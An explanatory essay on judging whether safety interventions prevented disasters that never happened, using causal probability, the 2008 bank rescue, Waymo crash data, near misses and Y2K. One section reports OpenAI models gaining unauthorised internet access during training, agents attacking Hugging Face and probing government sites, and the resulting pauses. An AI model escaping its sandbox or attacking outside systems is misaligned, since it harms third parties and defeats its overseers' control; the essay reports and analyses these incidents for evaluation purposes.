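# How to judge whether a safety intervention worked when the disaster it aimed at never happened

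## What has to be true for an intervention to have prevented a disaster

An intervention is a deliberate act meant to lower the probability or the size of a harm. Examples include flood barriers, vaccination campaigns, bank rescues, and the measures companies and governments take to make artificial intelligence safer. It is hard to judge whether an intervention prevented a disaster, because we would expect a quiet year after a new safeguard whether it stopped a disaster or none was coming.

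In 2008, governments and central banks spent and lent enormous sums to keep the financial system from collapsing. Economists have argued ever since about whether this rescue prevented a depression. The answer depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody has observed.

### Two outcomes, one of them never seen

Statisticians put the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Take any case to which someone might apply an intervention: a patient, a bank, a country in a given year. It has one outcome with the intervention and another without it, and the effect of the intervention on that case is the difference between the two. Only one of them ever occurs. If the intervention went ahead, the missing outcome is the counterfactual, what would have happened had nobody intervened. (Which alternative to compare with is a choice in itself, since "not this" can mean many things.)

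Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the impossibility of observing both outcomes on the same case the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course, nobody can observe the score that the same child would have got on the old one. Holland points out that even crediting a switch with turning on a light rests on an assumption, that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been going on and off by itself, one flick of the switch would prove little. Financial panics are more like that faulty light, so the absence of a panic after an intervention is little proof that the intervention prevented one.

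Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist may assume that a case is stable, so that its behaviour yesterday, without the treatment, shows what would have happened today without it. Or a statistician may estimate the average effect over many cases, some with the treatment and some without. Both approaches need assumptions that nobody can test, and the statistical one also changes the question from what the treatment did in this case to what it does on average.

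People often confuse the claim that an intervention lowered the hazard, which is the probability that the disaster occurs in a given period, with the claim that it prevented a disaster this time. A driver who wears a seat belt all year and never crashes has lowered her risk of death, but the belt has not saved her life. Likewise, an intervention can be worth making even if it has prevented nothing so far.

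### From a lower hazard to a disaster averted

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what connects the two claims. They define the probability of necessity: given that a supposed cause and an event both occurred, how likely is it that the event would not have occurred without the cause? Let the cause be the intervention and let the event be the absence of a disaster. Write p0 for the probability of disaster without the intervention and p1 for the probability with it. Under two assumptions, to which the argument returns below, the probability that a disaster would have occurred without the intervention, given that none occurred with it, is

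(p0 − p1) / (1 − p1)

Suppose the risk of disaster in a given period is 10% without the intervention (p0) and 5% with it (p1). Out of 1,000 periods that are alike in every observable way, 100 would end in disaster without the intervention and 50 with it. So 950 periods are quiet with the intervention in place, and 900 of those would have been quiet anyway. The intervention prevented a disaster in the other 50. It halved the risk, which is a great achievement when the disaster is serious, but the chance that it prevented a disaster in any one quiet period is only 50 out of 950, or about 5.3%.

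| p0 (without) | p1 (with) | Probability that the intervention averted a disaster, given that none occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

In four of the five rows the intervention halves the hazard, and the probability that it averted a disaster ranges from 0.5% to 82%. That probability depends mainly on how great the danger was at the outset. Even a perfect intervention, with p1 at zero, has only a probability of p0 of having averted anything. So we can say an intervention "more likely than not" averted a disaster in a given period only if the disaster was more likely than not without it.

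The probability grows with each quiet period. If the hazards stay at 10% and 5% and the periods are independent, the chance that the intervention averted at least one disaster is about 66% after twenty quiet periods. That calculation treats both hazards as known, but a long quiet run is also evidence about what they are.

If nobody intervened and the disaster happened, the probability that the intervention would have prevented it is (p0 − p1)/p0. In the same example, this is 50%, compared with a 5% chance that the safeguard prevented a disaster when it was in place and none happened. This difference may be part of why people get more blame for safeguards they left out than credit for those they put in.

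### What the formula takes for granted

The first assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, is that the intervention never causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. Without this assumption, the 50 disasters that remain in the example need not be among the original 100. At the extreme, the intervention prevents all 100 and causes 50 new ones, so it prevented a disaster in 100 of the 950 quiet periods. The share of quiet periods in which it prevented a disaster can therefore be anywhere from 5.3% to 10.5%, and no amount of data on how often disasters occur with and without the intervention will narrow that range.

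Bank rescues do not obviously meet this condition, because they create moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when they expect someone to protect them. Mishkin, who sat on the board of the US Federal Reserve in the summer of 2008, argues in *Over The Cliff* (2010) that if the authorities had saved the bank Lehman Brothers, other firms might have taken more risk, perhaps setting up a larger crash later.

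The second assumption, exogeneity, is that nobody chose the intervention in response to the danger. In practice people nearly always do. Suppose that half of all periods are tense, with a 20% probability of disaster, and half are calm, with a probability of 2%. Officials intervene in every tense period and no calm ones, and they cut the risk in the tense periods to 10%. An observer who compares the records sees disasters in 10% of the periods with an intervention and 2% of those without, and concludes that intervening is dangerous. With those two rates, the formula gives −9%, which is impossible for a probability.

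Tian and Pearl add a correction term for the difference between how often disasters occurred in untreated periods and how often they would have occurred across all periods if nobody had ever intervened. In this example, the term adds 20 percentage points and brings the answer to 11%, the same as the formula gives for tense periods alone. The second rate is hard to get because an evaluator must learn it from an experiment or assume it, and nobody runs experiments in which a central bank leaves half of all panics alone.

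Tian and Pearl also assume that fixed conditions determine what would have happened in each period without the intervention, and that we are uncertain only because we do not know those conditions. They concede that this suits medicine better than economics, where new shocks keep arriving. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study cases where outcomes stay random even after every cause is in place. If there is also no hidden factor at work, the fact that no disaster occurred with the intervention gives no information about what would have happened without it. The probability that the intervention averted a disaster is then p0, or 10% in the example.

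So the same two hazards can give an answer of 5.3%, 10% or 10.5%, depending on what we assume about the mechanism. The difference hardly matters for a decision, since all three are small, and an error in p0 would matter far more.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, give a medical example in which the mechanism also matters morally. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, so the two would look the same in a trial that recorded only recoveries and deaths.

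But only treatment 2 harms anyone. Every patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have survived without it, so it harms one patient in ten. Richens and his co-authors define the harm of an action by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default such as no treatment. They get a harm of 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

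The two treatments also differ in the share of survivors the drug saved. Of 100 patients on treatment 1, 80 survived. Fifty of them would have lived anyway, so the drug saved the other 30, or 37.5% of the survivors. Treatment 2 also left 80 survivors, but it saved 40 of them, or 50%, and killed ten patients who would otherwise have lived. A doctor who knows the exact recovery rates still cannot say how likely it is that the drug saved a surviving patient unless she also knows how the drug works.

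Trials at least provide the recovery rates. Someone judging a rescue or an AI safeguard often has only one case and one outcome, so they need other evidence for the mechanism and for the risk of disaster with and without the intervention.

### The rescue of 2008

In August 2007, losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) began to strain parts of the American financial system. For a year the damage looked containable. Then, as Mishkin recounts, Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest American investment bank, with more than $600 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had sold over $400 billion of insurance against losses on mortgage securities and could no longer fund itself.

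On the same day, investors ran on the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that took in cash, lent it out for short periods and promised to pay back a dollar per share on demand. It held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could not keep the promise. The run spread, and between September and October the assets of money market funds for institutions fell from $1.36 trillion to $0.97 trillion. Banks and companies had relied on that money for short-term borrowing.

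On 19 September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson proposed the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which was to spend up to $700 billion on bad mortgage assets. Congress voted it down on 29 September and passed it on 3 October. Agreeing on prices for the assets proved unworkable, so the Treasury instead used the money to buy shares in banks, which gave them more capital to absorb losses. The U.S. Treasury's announcement of 14 October, *U.S. Government Actions to Strengthen Market Stability* (2008), offered $250 billion of this capital, and nine large firms had already signed up for half of it. The same announcement included a federal guarantee of bank debt and details of a new Federal Reserve programme to buy companies' short-term debt. Anyone assessing what the capital did has to separate its effects from those of the guarantee and the Federal Reserve programme.

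TARP cost less than expected at its launch. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) put its net cost at $31 billion, on payments of $444 billion. The main programme of capital injections accounted for $205 billion of those payments and made the government a profit of $16 billion. These figures don't show whether TARP prevented anything, because a bank that never needed a loan can still repay it in full.

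The Federal Reserve, meanwhile, lent on a larger scale. Weinberg, in *Federal Reserve Credit Programs During the Meltdown*, describes its lending facilities, each of them aimed at a particular market. The largest were these:

| Facility | Who got the money | Announced | Peak lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Auction Facility | Banks, through auctions | December 2007 | $493 billion |
| Dollar swap lines | Foreign central banks, to lend on to their own banks | From December 2007 | $586 billion |
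| Term Securities Lending Facility | Securities dealers, who received Treasury securities in place of cash | March 2008 | $236 billion |
| Money market fund facility (AMLF) | Banks that bought short-term debt from money market funds | September 2008 | $152 billion |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Companies and banks that issue short-term debt | October 2008 | $350 billion |

The usual gauge of fear in this period is the credit spread, the extra interest a risky borrower pays over a safe one. One of these, the TED spread, is the gap between the rate at which banks lend to each other for three months and the rate on three-month government bills. In Mishkin's account it averaged about 0.4 percentage points before August 2007. It was about 1 point in the week before Lehman failed, passed 3 points on 17 September and 4.5 points by 10 October. By January 2009 it was back below 1 point.

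That fall in the spread does not by itself show that the rescue worked, because the spread would also have fallen if the panic had ended on its own. The Federal Reserve states that its emergency lending programmes "achieved their intended purposes with no loss to taxpayers". Mishkin reasons more carefully, starting from the likely course of events without the policies. He believes that government action helped to prevent a far deeper recession and possibly a depression.

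### The AI interventions in question

Interventions on AI vary a good deal in what they act on and when.

- A safeguard on a model is a filter, or training to refuse, that keeps users from getting dangerous help, for example with a weapon or a cyberattack.
- Monitoring means that people or software watch what an AI system does and stop it when it oversteps its task.
- Security measures keep thieves away from a model, or keep a model under test away from the internet.
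- A delayed release holds a finished model back from the public while its developer tests or repairs it.
- A training pause stops work on a more capable model for some time.
- A law obliges developers to test, report or hold back, with penalties if they do not.

Bank rescues and AI safeguards are hard to evaluate for some of the same reasons. The people in charge act because they are worried, so exogeneity fails. They also tend to take several measures at once, and others adjust to what they do. A bank that expects a rescue may take more risk, and a developer who trusts a filter may release a model they would otherwise have held back. The filter might then contribute to a disaster, so monotonicity may fail too.

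The main difference is what people could see when they acted. By October 2008 a panic was under way. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failure within a week or two. His count can be disputed, but it is hard to dispute that p0 was high, and when p0 is high even a moderately effective rescue has a good chance of having prevented something. The argument about 2008 is therefore mostly about how large a disaster the rescue prevented. A severe recession came anyway, with unemployment above 10% by October 2009, and the rescuers claim to have prevented something worse.

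Most AI interventions come before any disaster has begun. An evaluator can't point to anything like a bank run, there is usually no price that rises with the danger, and serious people disagree about p0 by large factors. Finance was in much the same position shortly before the 2008 panic. On 8 September, a week before Lehman failed, official forecasters were still unsure whether the slowdown would count as a recession, and they expected unemployment of 6.2% in 2009. The closer financial parallel to an AI safeguard would be a rule that curbed subprime lending some years earlier. If such a rule had worked, critics could have pointed to its costs and asked what crisis it had prevented.

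## Saying what would have happened instead

An evaluator has to begin by writing down what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody might have responded, the same people might have done the next-best thing, they might have done the same thing later, or someone else might have done it. Each alternative gives a different estimate of the intervention's effect.

Suppose a town builds a flood barrier. The river floods an unprotected town in 4% of years, a town with sandbags in 2%, and a town with the barrier in 1%. Over ten years, the town can expect 0.1 floods with the barrier in place. How many floods the barrier averts depends on what would have happened otherwise:

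| What would have happened otherwise | Expected floods in ten years | Floods the barrier averts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The town puts out sandbags | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The town does nothing for three years, then builds the same barrier | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| The regional government builds the same barrier at the same time | 0.10 | 0 |

The barrier works equally well in all four rows. In the last row, the town would have been just as dry without its decision, so the decision averts nothing and only changes who pays.

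Usually nobody knows which alternative would have happened, but an evaluator can weight them by how likely each was. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the town would have done nothing, a 50% chance that it would have used sandbags, a 20% chance that it would have built the barrier late, and a 10% chance that the region would have stepped in. The barrier then averts about 0.13 floods on average, less than half the figure from comparing it with doing nothing.

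The choice of alternative also determines p0, the probability of disaster without the intervention. Two people can agree on every fact about the river and still give different values for p0, because one imagines bare banks and the other imagines sandbags.

### What to compare the 2008 rescue with

In July 2010 the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi published an influential simulation of the American economy with and without the rescue, and concluded that the rescue had prevented a much deeper slump. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, responded within days in the center's *New Economic Study* (2010). He objected that they had compared the rescue with doing nothing while the financial system collapsed. He wrote that the same method could show that people who don't eat chicken will starve, as long as one assumes that they eat nothing else.

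Baker's alternative was to let Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley fail while the Federal Reserve kept flooding the system with liquidity, meaning ready cash for institutions that need it. In a longer version a few days later, Baker (2010) added that the firms would go into receivership, in which an official takes charge of a failed firm on behalf of its creditors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks, would take over their banking units.

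The Federal Reserve lends heavily both in Baker's scenario and in reality, so the benefits of that lending largely cancel out. The evaluator then has to measure the effect of keeping a few large firms alive. That effect could be much smaller than that of the whole rescue, and it could even be negative if the firms' survival encouraged recklessness later. Blinder and Zandi's estimate does not isolate this effect, because they removed the lending along with everything else.

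But Baker didn't estimate his own alternative either, and he conceded that it would be hard to work out in detail. His objection shows that their study didn't establish whether the rescue was better than a sensible substitute, but it doesn't show that the rescue did little.

The best reply to Baker is that his substitute was not available, so it is fair to compare what officials did with doing nothing. In the autumn of 2008, the FDIC could take over an insured bank, but no official had the power to put a large investment bank, or the parent company of a large commercial bank, into receivership. Congress created that power in the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on 21 July 2010, eight days before Baker's first article. Until then, such a firm would have gone through an ordinary bankruptcy, as Lehman Brothers did, and Citigroup was about three times Lehman's size.

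Liang, McConnell and Swagel (2018), in *Evidence on Outcomes*, partly support this reply. They point out that until Congress passed the law authorizing TARP on 3 October 2008, officials lacked many of the powers that proved most important. All three had held senior posts at the Federal Reserve or the Treasury during the crisis, so they were in a position to know, but they also had reason to defend what was done.

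The weeks after Lehman failed were a rough test of Baker's idea on one firm. The Federal Reserve lent enormous sums, but the TED spread kept rising into October. This is some evidence that liquidity alone could not have contained the failure of several larger firms. The evidence isn't strong, because Lehman went through a disorderly bankruptcy and the Federal Reserve had not yet opened its facility for companies' short-term debt.

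A defender of Baker could answer that TARP needed a new law too, and Congress passed it two weeks after Paulson proposed it. Perhaps Congress could have created a receivership power just as quickly. Using that power would have been harder, since officials would have had to take control of four global firms while investors were already pulling their money out. The reply to Baker therefore works against carrying out his plan in October 2008, but much less well against starting it in March, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed and officials still had six months to prepare.

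Nobody has shown which course would have turned out better. Liang and her co-authors think the government's actions prevented what might have been a second Great Depression, but say they can offer little insight into whether other actions would have done better.

### Tests for a counterfactual

Historians and political scientists have faced this problem for longer than evaluators of bank rescues have. A historian who says that an assassination caused a war is also making a claim about what would have happened if the assassin had missed. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed tests for such claims in their edited volume *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Three of the tests are especially useful here.

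A counterfactual should specify what changes, when it changes and which outcome the evaluator will compare. "Without the bailout" is too vague. A clear version would be "Congress rejects TARP again on 3 October 2008, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC carry on with the powers they already have, and we compare unemployment at the end of 2009."

The counterfactual should also change as little history as possible. The House of Representatives had already voted TARP down once, so imagining a second rejection requires only a small change. Imagining that officials did nothing at all requires a much larger one, because the Federal Reserve had been lending to ease the strains for more than a year, and we would have to explain why it stopped. Officials who would do nothing in October would probably have let Bear Stearns collapse without help in March, in which case the panic might have come sooner and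 taken another form.

The third test is whether the steps that lead from the change to the outcome fit well-established theory and the record of similar cases, as they should. Anyone who says the four firms could have failed without much damage has to reconcile that with what usually happens to lending when large banks fail, while those who say a depression would have followed need to account for the banking crises that did not end in one.

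A counterfactual can fail the second test and still be useful. Baker's plan differs enough from what American officials were able or willing to do in 2008 that it is a poor guide to what would have happened without TARP, but it is more useful for working out how a government should prepare for the next crisis.

### The Great Depression as a benchmark

People who defend the rescue often use the Great Depression to represent what would have happened without it. The choice of comparison greatly changes the rescue's apparent effect on unemployment, which averaged 9.3% in the United States in 2009. The rescue appears to have raised unemployment by about three points if the comparison is the official forecast of 6.2% from early September 2008, but to have kept it down by almost 16 points if the comparison is 1933, when unemployment was about 25% by the usual estimate.

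Neither comparison is fair. The forecasters wrote before Lehman failed, so their figure leaves out the panic that prompted the rescue. The figure for 1933 reflects many things besides the lack of a bank rescue. When the Depression began, the United States had no federal deposit insurance, which gave savers good reason to run on their banks, and no national unemployment insurance. The gold standard limited what the Federal Reserve could do, and federal spending was about 3% of the economy, compared with about 20% in 2008. Anyone who uses the 1930s as the counterfactual for TARP therefore gives TARP credit for these later protections as well.

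Liang and her co-authors call the Depression a "possible counterfactual", but warn that such comparisons don't control for differences in starting conditions. To justify the comparison, an evaluator would have to show that the shock in 2008 was about as large as the one that began in 1929, and that bank failures would have reduced credit, prices and output in much the same way despite the protections built up since. The policies would also have to match. The Federal Reserve let the money supply shrink by about a third between 1929 and 1933, so the 1930s are the wrong comparison if the alternative to TARP still includes a Federal Reserve that cuts interest rates and lends freely.

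A broader set of crises gives a more modest benchmark. Liang and her co-authors cite work by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff on 100 banking crises since 1850, 63 of them in advanced economies. In those 63, output per person fell by 9.6% on average over 2.9 years, and took 7.3 years to return to its earlier peak. In the United States after 2007, output per person fell by 5.5% over six quarters and recovered in less than six years.

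This is encouraging, but governments intervened in many of those crises too, so the comparison is between the American response and a mixture of weak and forceful ones. It gives some evidence of whether the Americans did better than usual, but less evidence of what would have happened if they had done nothing. The size of the shock also varied. Christina and David Romer allow for this with an index of how badly credit was disrupted in 24 countries. In late 2008 the United States reached the worst score in their sample. Its economy then grew about as much as they would have predicted over two years, and clearly more over four.

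### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models gained limited internet access during training, when it should have been offline. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company first stopped the affected run, then decided to pause the others, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

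This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. In July, some of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, took the September incident as a sign that the security work after July had not been enough.

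To judge the second pause, we need to specify an outcome and a period. The outcome here is serious harm by one of these models to someone outside the company, and we consider the eleven days of the pause separately from the months after it. During the pause, the hazard from the paused work was close to zero, because a model that isn't running can't attack anyone. After 1 October, the pause could lower the hazard only through what OpenAI had learned or repaired during it.

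| Alternative | What would have happened | What the pause gets credit for averting |
|---|---|---|
| No response | All runs continue, including the affected one, and the gap stays open | Any harm from all of these runs until someone closes the gap |
| Next-best response | OpenAI stops the affected run and closes the gap while other runs continue | Harm from the other runs before the repair, or later through weaknesses that OpenAI would have found too late |
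| Same response, later | OpenAI carries on and pauses after the next serious escape | Harm up to and including that escape |
| Same response, by someone else | A government or another body orders the same halt in the same days | Almost nothing |

People who say that the pause stopped a rogue AI have in mind the first alternative, in which OpenAI ignored the escape. This is hard to believe, because both OpenAI's rules and its behaviour in July would have to have been different. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published a month before the incident, describes the company's rule for the most serious alerts from its monitoring system. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

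The second alternative changes the least about what happened. OpenAI had already stopped the affected run, so we only have to suppose that it didn't later stop everything else. The effect of the pause then depends on how exposed the other runs were, how quickly engineers could have closed the gap while those runs continued, and whether the wider halt led to other repairs. There is some evidence on the last point. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, OpenAI's own testing found further weaknesses in its training environment, which OpenAI has since patched.

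Those repairs count in favour of the pause only if it brought them forward or kept models from running behind weak defences while OpenAI looked for weaknesses. OpenAI could have done that search without stopping all its other work. It could also have kept these models off the internet without a pause, a restriction that Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says it imposed when training resumed. This restriction may turn out to be the more important safeguard, and an evaluator should not credit all of its benefits to the eleven-day pause.

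A later pause is plausible too. In July, OpenAI had stopped only after its agents attacked an outside company, and in September it said it expected to have to pause again. Pausing early averted very little if the next escape would have been as limited as the one on 20 September, but a good deal if it would have been as bad as the attack on Hugging Face, or worse. OpenAI has disclosed dozens of incidents from before its security work in August, so an evaluator has a rough record of how often and how badly its models overstepped. The hazard in late September was probably lower than that record suggests, because the defences had improved, but it may have been higher if the models had become more capable.

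Few signs point to the fourth alternative. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that President Trump, asked about AI that same week, ruled out "putting on brakes". Nor was there an agreed practice among developers that would have forced OpenAI's hand. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), its rival Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards it had set out. Lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, but nobody seemed about to order a halt within days. (What competitors did while OpenAI stood still affects the total risk, whichever alternative we choose.)

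On this evidence, the narrower halt and the later pause deserve most of the weight. Which matters more depends on who is asking. To decide whether to stop everything after the next escape or only the affected run, OpenAI's managers need the comparison with the narrower halt. A legislator who wants to make such pauses compulsory needs a comparison with what companies would do without a law. If they would all pause anyway, the law would add little safety, even if every pause averted a disaster.

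## Weighing the fact that nothing happened

After choosing a counterfactual, an evaluator can start with the fact that the disaster did not happen. This supports the intervention less than it seems to, because a quiet period is even more likely if there was never much danger than if the intervention worked.

### Ten quiet years

Suppose a government introduces a safeguard, and ten years pass without the disaster it feared. Consider three explanations:

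- A: There was little danger. The hazard was 1% a year, and nobody needed the safeguard.
- B: The safeguard worked. The hazard was 10% a year, and the safeguard cut it to 5%.
- C: The safeguard did nothing. The hazard was 10% a year and stayed there.

The probability of ten quiet years in a row is about 0.90 (0.99 to the power of ten) if there was little danger, about 0.60 (0.95 to the power of ten) if the safeguard worked, and about 0.35 if the safeguard did nothing.

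Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn these figures into beliefs. The evaluator takes the probability she gave each explanation at the outset, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If she began by thinking the three equally likely, she gets this:

| Explanation | Belief before | Probability of ten quiet years | Belief after |
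|---|---|---|---|
| A: little danger | 33% | 0.90 | 49% |
| B: the safeguard worked | 33% | 0.60 | 32% |
| C: the safeguard did nothing | 33% | 0.35 | 19% |

A decade without a disaster is 1.7 times as likely if the safeguard worked as if it did nothing, so anyone who is already certain of the danger should become more confident in the safeguard. But such a decade is 1.5 times as likely if there was little danger as if the safeguard worked. The two effects nearly cancel, and the evaluator's belief that the safeguard worked falls from 33% to 32%. "Worked" means only that the safeguard lowered the hazard. By the formula for an averted disaster, the chance that it actually averted one during the decade is about 13.5%.

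Her starting point affects her conclusion more than the ten years do. Someone who began with 10% on "little danger" and split the rest evenly would raise her belief in the safeguard from 45% to 52%. A sceptic who began with 80% on "little danger" would lower his from 10% to 7%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 35 percentage points to 45.

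Waiting longer doesn't help much. It would take about 55 years without a disaster before that record was 20 times as likely with a working safeguard as with a useless one. By then, the record would also be almost ten times as likely if there had been little danger all along as it would be with a working safeguard.

### The rule of three

Statisticians can quickly estimate how little a clean record rules out. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability in each trial is about 3/n. If that probability is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n. If p were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no events would be below 5%.

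After ten years without a disaster, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the annual hazard at 30%, and the exact calculation puts it at 26%. Ten such years therefore cannot rule out a one-in-four chance of disaster each year. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 60 years without a disaster, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. These bounds apply only to the hazard with the intervention in place, so even a very long record cannot show what the hazard would have been without it.

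### When the harm is common

Counting works far better when harm is frequent. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and we can treat replacing human drivers with software as an intervention against crashes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for its cars and about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. If the cars were no safer than people, chance would move their total only about 60 above or below 1,025.

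When the harm is rare, a single city may provide too little data to judge by. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) counted no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles, where it would have expected about 1.2 from a typical driver. A typical driver would also have had none over that distance about 30% of the time, and by the rule of three the figures are compatible with cars 2.5 times as dangerous as human drivers. Waymo gets enough data on serious crashes only by pooling its cities. Across them it reports 55 fewer than expected, a 95% reduction, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

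When hundreds of crashes would be expected, the remaining doubt is about the comparison with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance, so the figures are a poor guide to how they would do elsewhere.

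Waymo's evaluators are still in a much better position than someone judging a bank rescue or a training pause. They can argue about whether the reduction is 35% or 82%, while in the example of the ten quiet years nobody could tell whether there had been a danger.

### Near misses

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch that was closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Sataua, Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The regulators were alarmed by a near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Crash totals over 271 million miles could not have settled their worry, because closed freeway lanes make up a tiny share of those miles.

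Near misses are useful because there are more of them. We can extend the example of the ten quiet years by assuming that one close call in ten turns into a disaster, whichever explanation is true. Over the decade we would then expect about one close call if there was little danger, five if the safeguard worked, and ten if it did nothing. A record of five close calls, all harmless, is more than 50 times as likely if the safeguard worked as if there was little danger, and between four and five times as likely as if the safeguard did nothing. That makes it far better evidence than the ten quiet years alone.

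The safeguard in this example prevents close calls, but some safeguards, such as seat belts, act only at the last moment and leave the number of close calls unchanged. In such cases, the evaluator could still use the count to show that the danger was real, but would need other evidence that the safeguard helped.

*Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) proposes a way to quantify near misses. Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, takes a real event and asks what change in the circumstances could have pushed it towards disaster, and how likely that change was. He later called this a "downward" counterfactual, because the imagined outcome is worse than the real one, and in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* he turns it into a systematic search through the historical record.

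His example of the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat shows how it works. A standard catalogue that came out shortly before 1995 listed one eruption there, in 1630. One eruption in about 365 years suggests a hazard of roughly 0.3% a year. But the volcano had also gone through three periods of unrest, in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, which the catalogue left out. Woo treats them as possible failed eruptions and calculates

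Pr(E) = f(U) × Pr(E|U)

Here f(U) is how often unrest occurs and Pr(E|U) is the probability that an episode of unrest leads to an eruption. With three episodes in a century, f(U) is about 0.03 a year. Woo estimates the hazard at about 1% a year, which implies that each episode had about a one in three chance of leading to an eruption. The volcano erupted in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital two years later.

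The estimate is open to challenge. If the hazard had been 1% in every year since 1630, the island would have had less than a 3% chance of staying quiet until 1995. Either unrest had become more frequent by the twentieth century, or one in three is too high, or the islanders had been lucky. With a one in ten chance per episode, the estimate falls back to 0.3%. Woo's method still requires a guess at the chance per episode, but specialists can study that one episode at a time, using seismic and chemical records.

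It is just as important to ask what kept each near miss from becoming a disaster. In October 2012, Superstorm Sandy reached Boston at low tide. Up to 6% of the city could have flooded if it had come at high tide, so Boston escaped because of timing, not flood policy. In December 1994, hijackers planned to fly a passenger jet into the Eiffel Tower. French intelligence learned of the plan from an informant, and commandos stormed the plane. Here people did prevent the attack, but they could have failed, since Woo puts the chance that the informant would have let them down at 10% or more.

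An intervention can also be right even if it saved nobody. In 1976 the French authorities evacuated part of Guadeloupe because they feared a major eruption, which never came. An evacuation has no effect on a volcano, so in this case, unlike most, we know that the people would have been safe without the intervention. Critics have long called the evacuation unnecessary. But Woo cites a later reconstruction that estimated the probability of an eruption from the evidence available at the time and found that the danger justified leaving.

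The weakness of all such reasoning is that almost anything could have gone worse. *Extreme non-event attribution*, a tongue-in-cheek piece from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suggests that Hurricane Erin's near miss may have saved the United States from a trillion-dollar disaster, and that human influence on the climate therefore deserves credit for the disasters it prevented. A near miss counts as evidence only in proportion to how near it was, and the joke works because it answers Woo's first question but skips his second.

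### The year 2000 bug

An evaluator can also check whether those who made less effort to prevent the disaster suffered more. The best-known test of this kind came on 1 January 2000. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900 and failed. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing the fault. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost at about $300 billion, and other estimates are as high as $500 billion. Very little went wrong on the day.

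Quiggin, an Australian economist, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of this money was wasted. He had said before the date that the fears were overblown, so he was defending his own forecast. His main evidence is that countries which did little also had few failures. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Italian repairs covered only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Several governments had made plans to evacuate embassy staff from countries they thought unprepared, but those countries fared about as well that night as Australia, which had spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars.

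One reply from defenders of the Y2K effort was that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed (The CFO, *Y2K aftermath*, 2000). Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that, according to the usual story, the worst trouble should have come in places that still relied on old machines and code.

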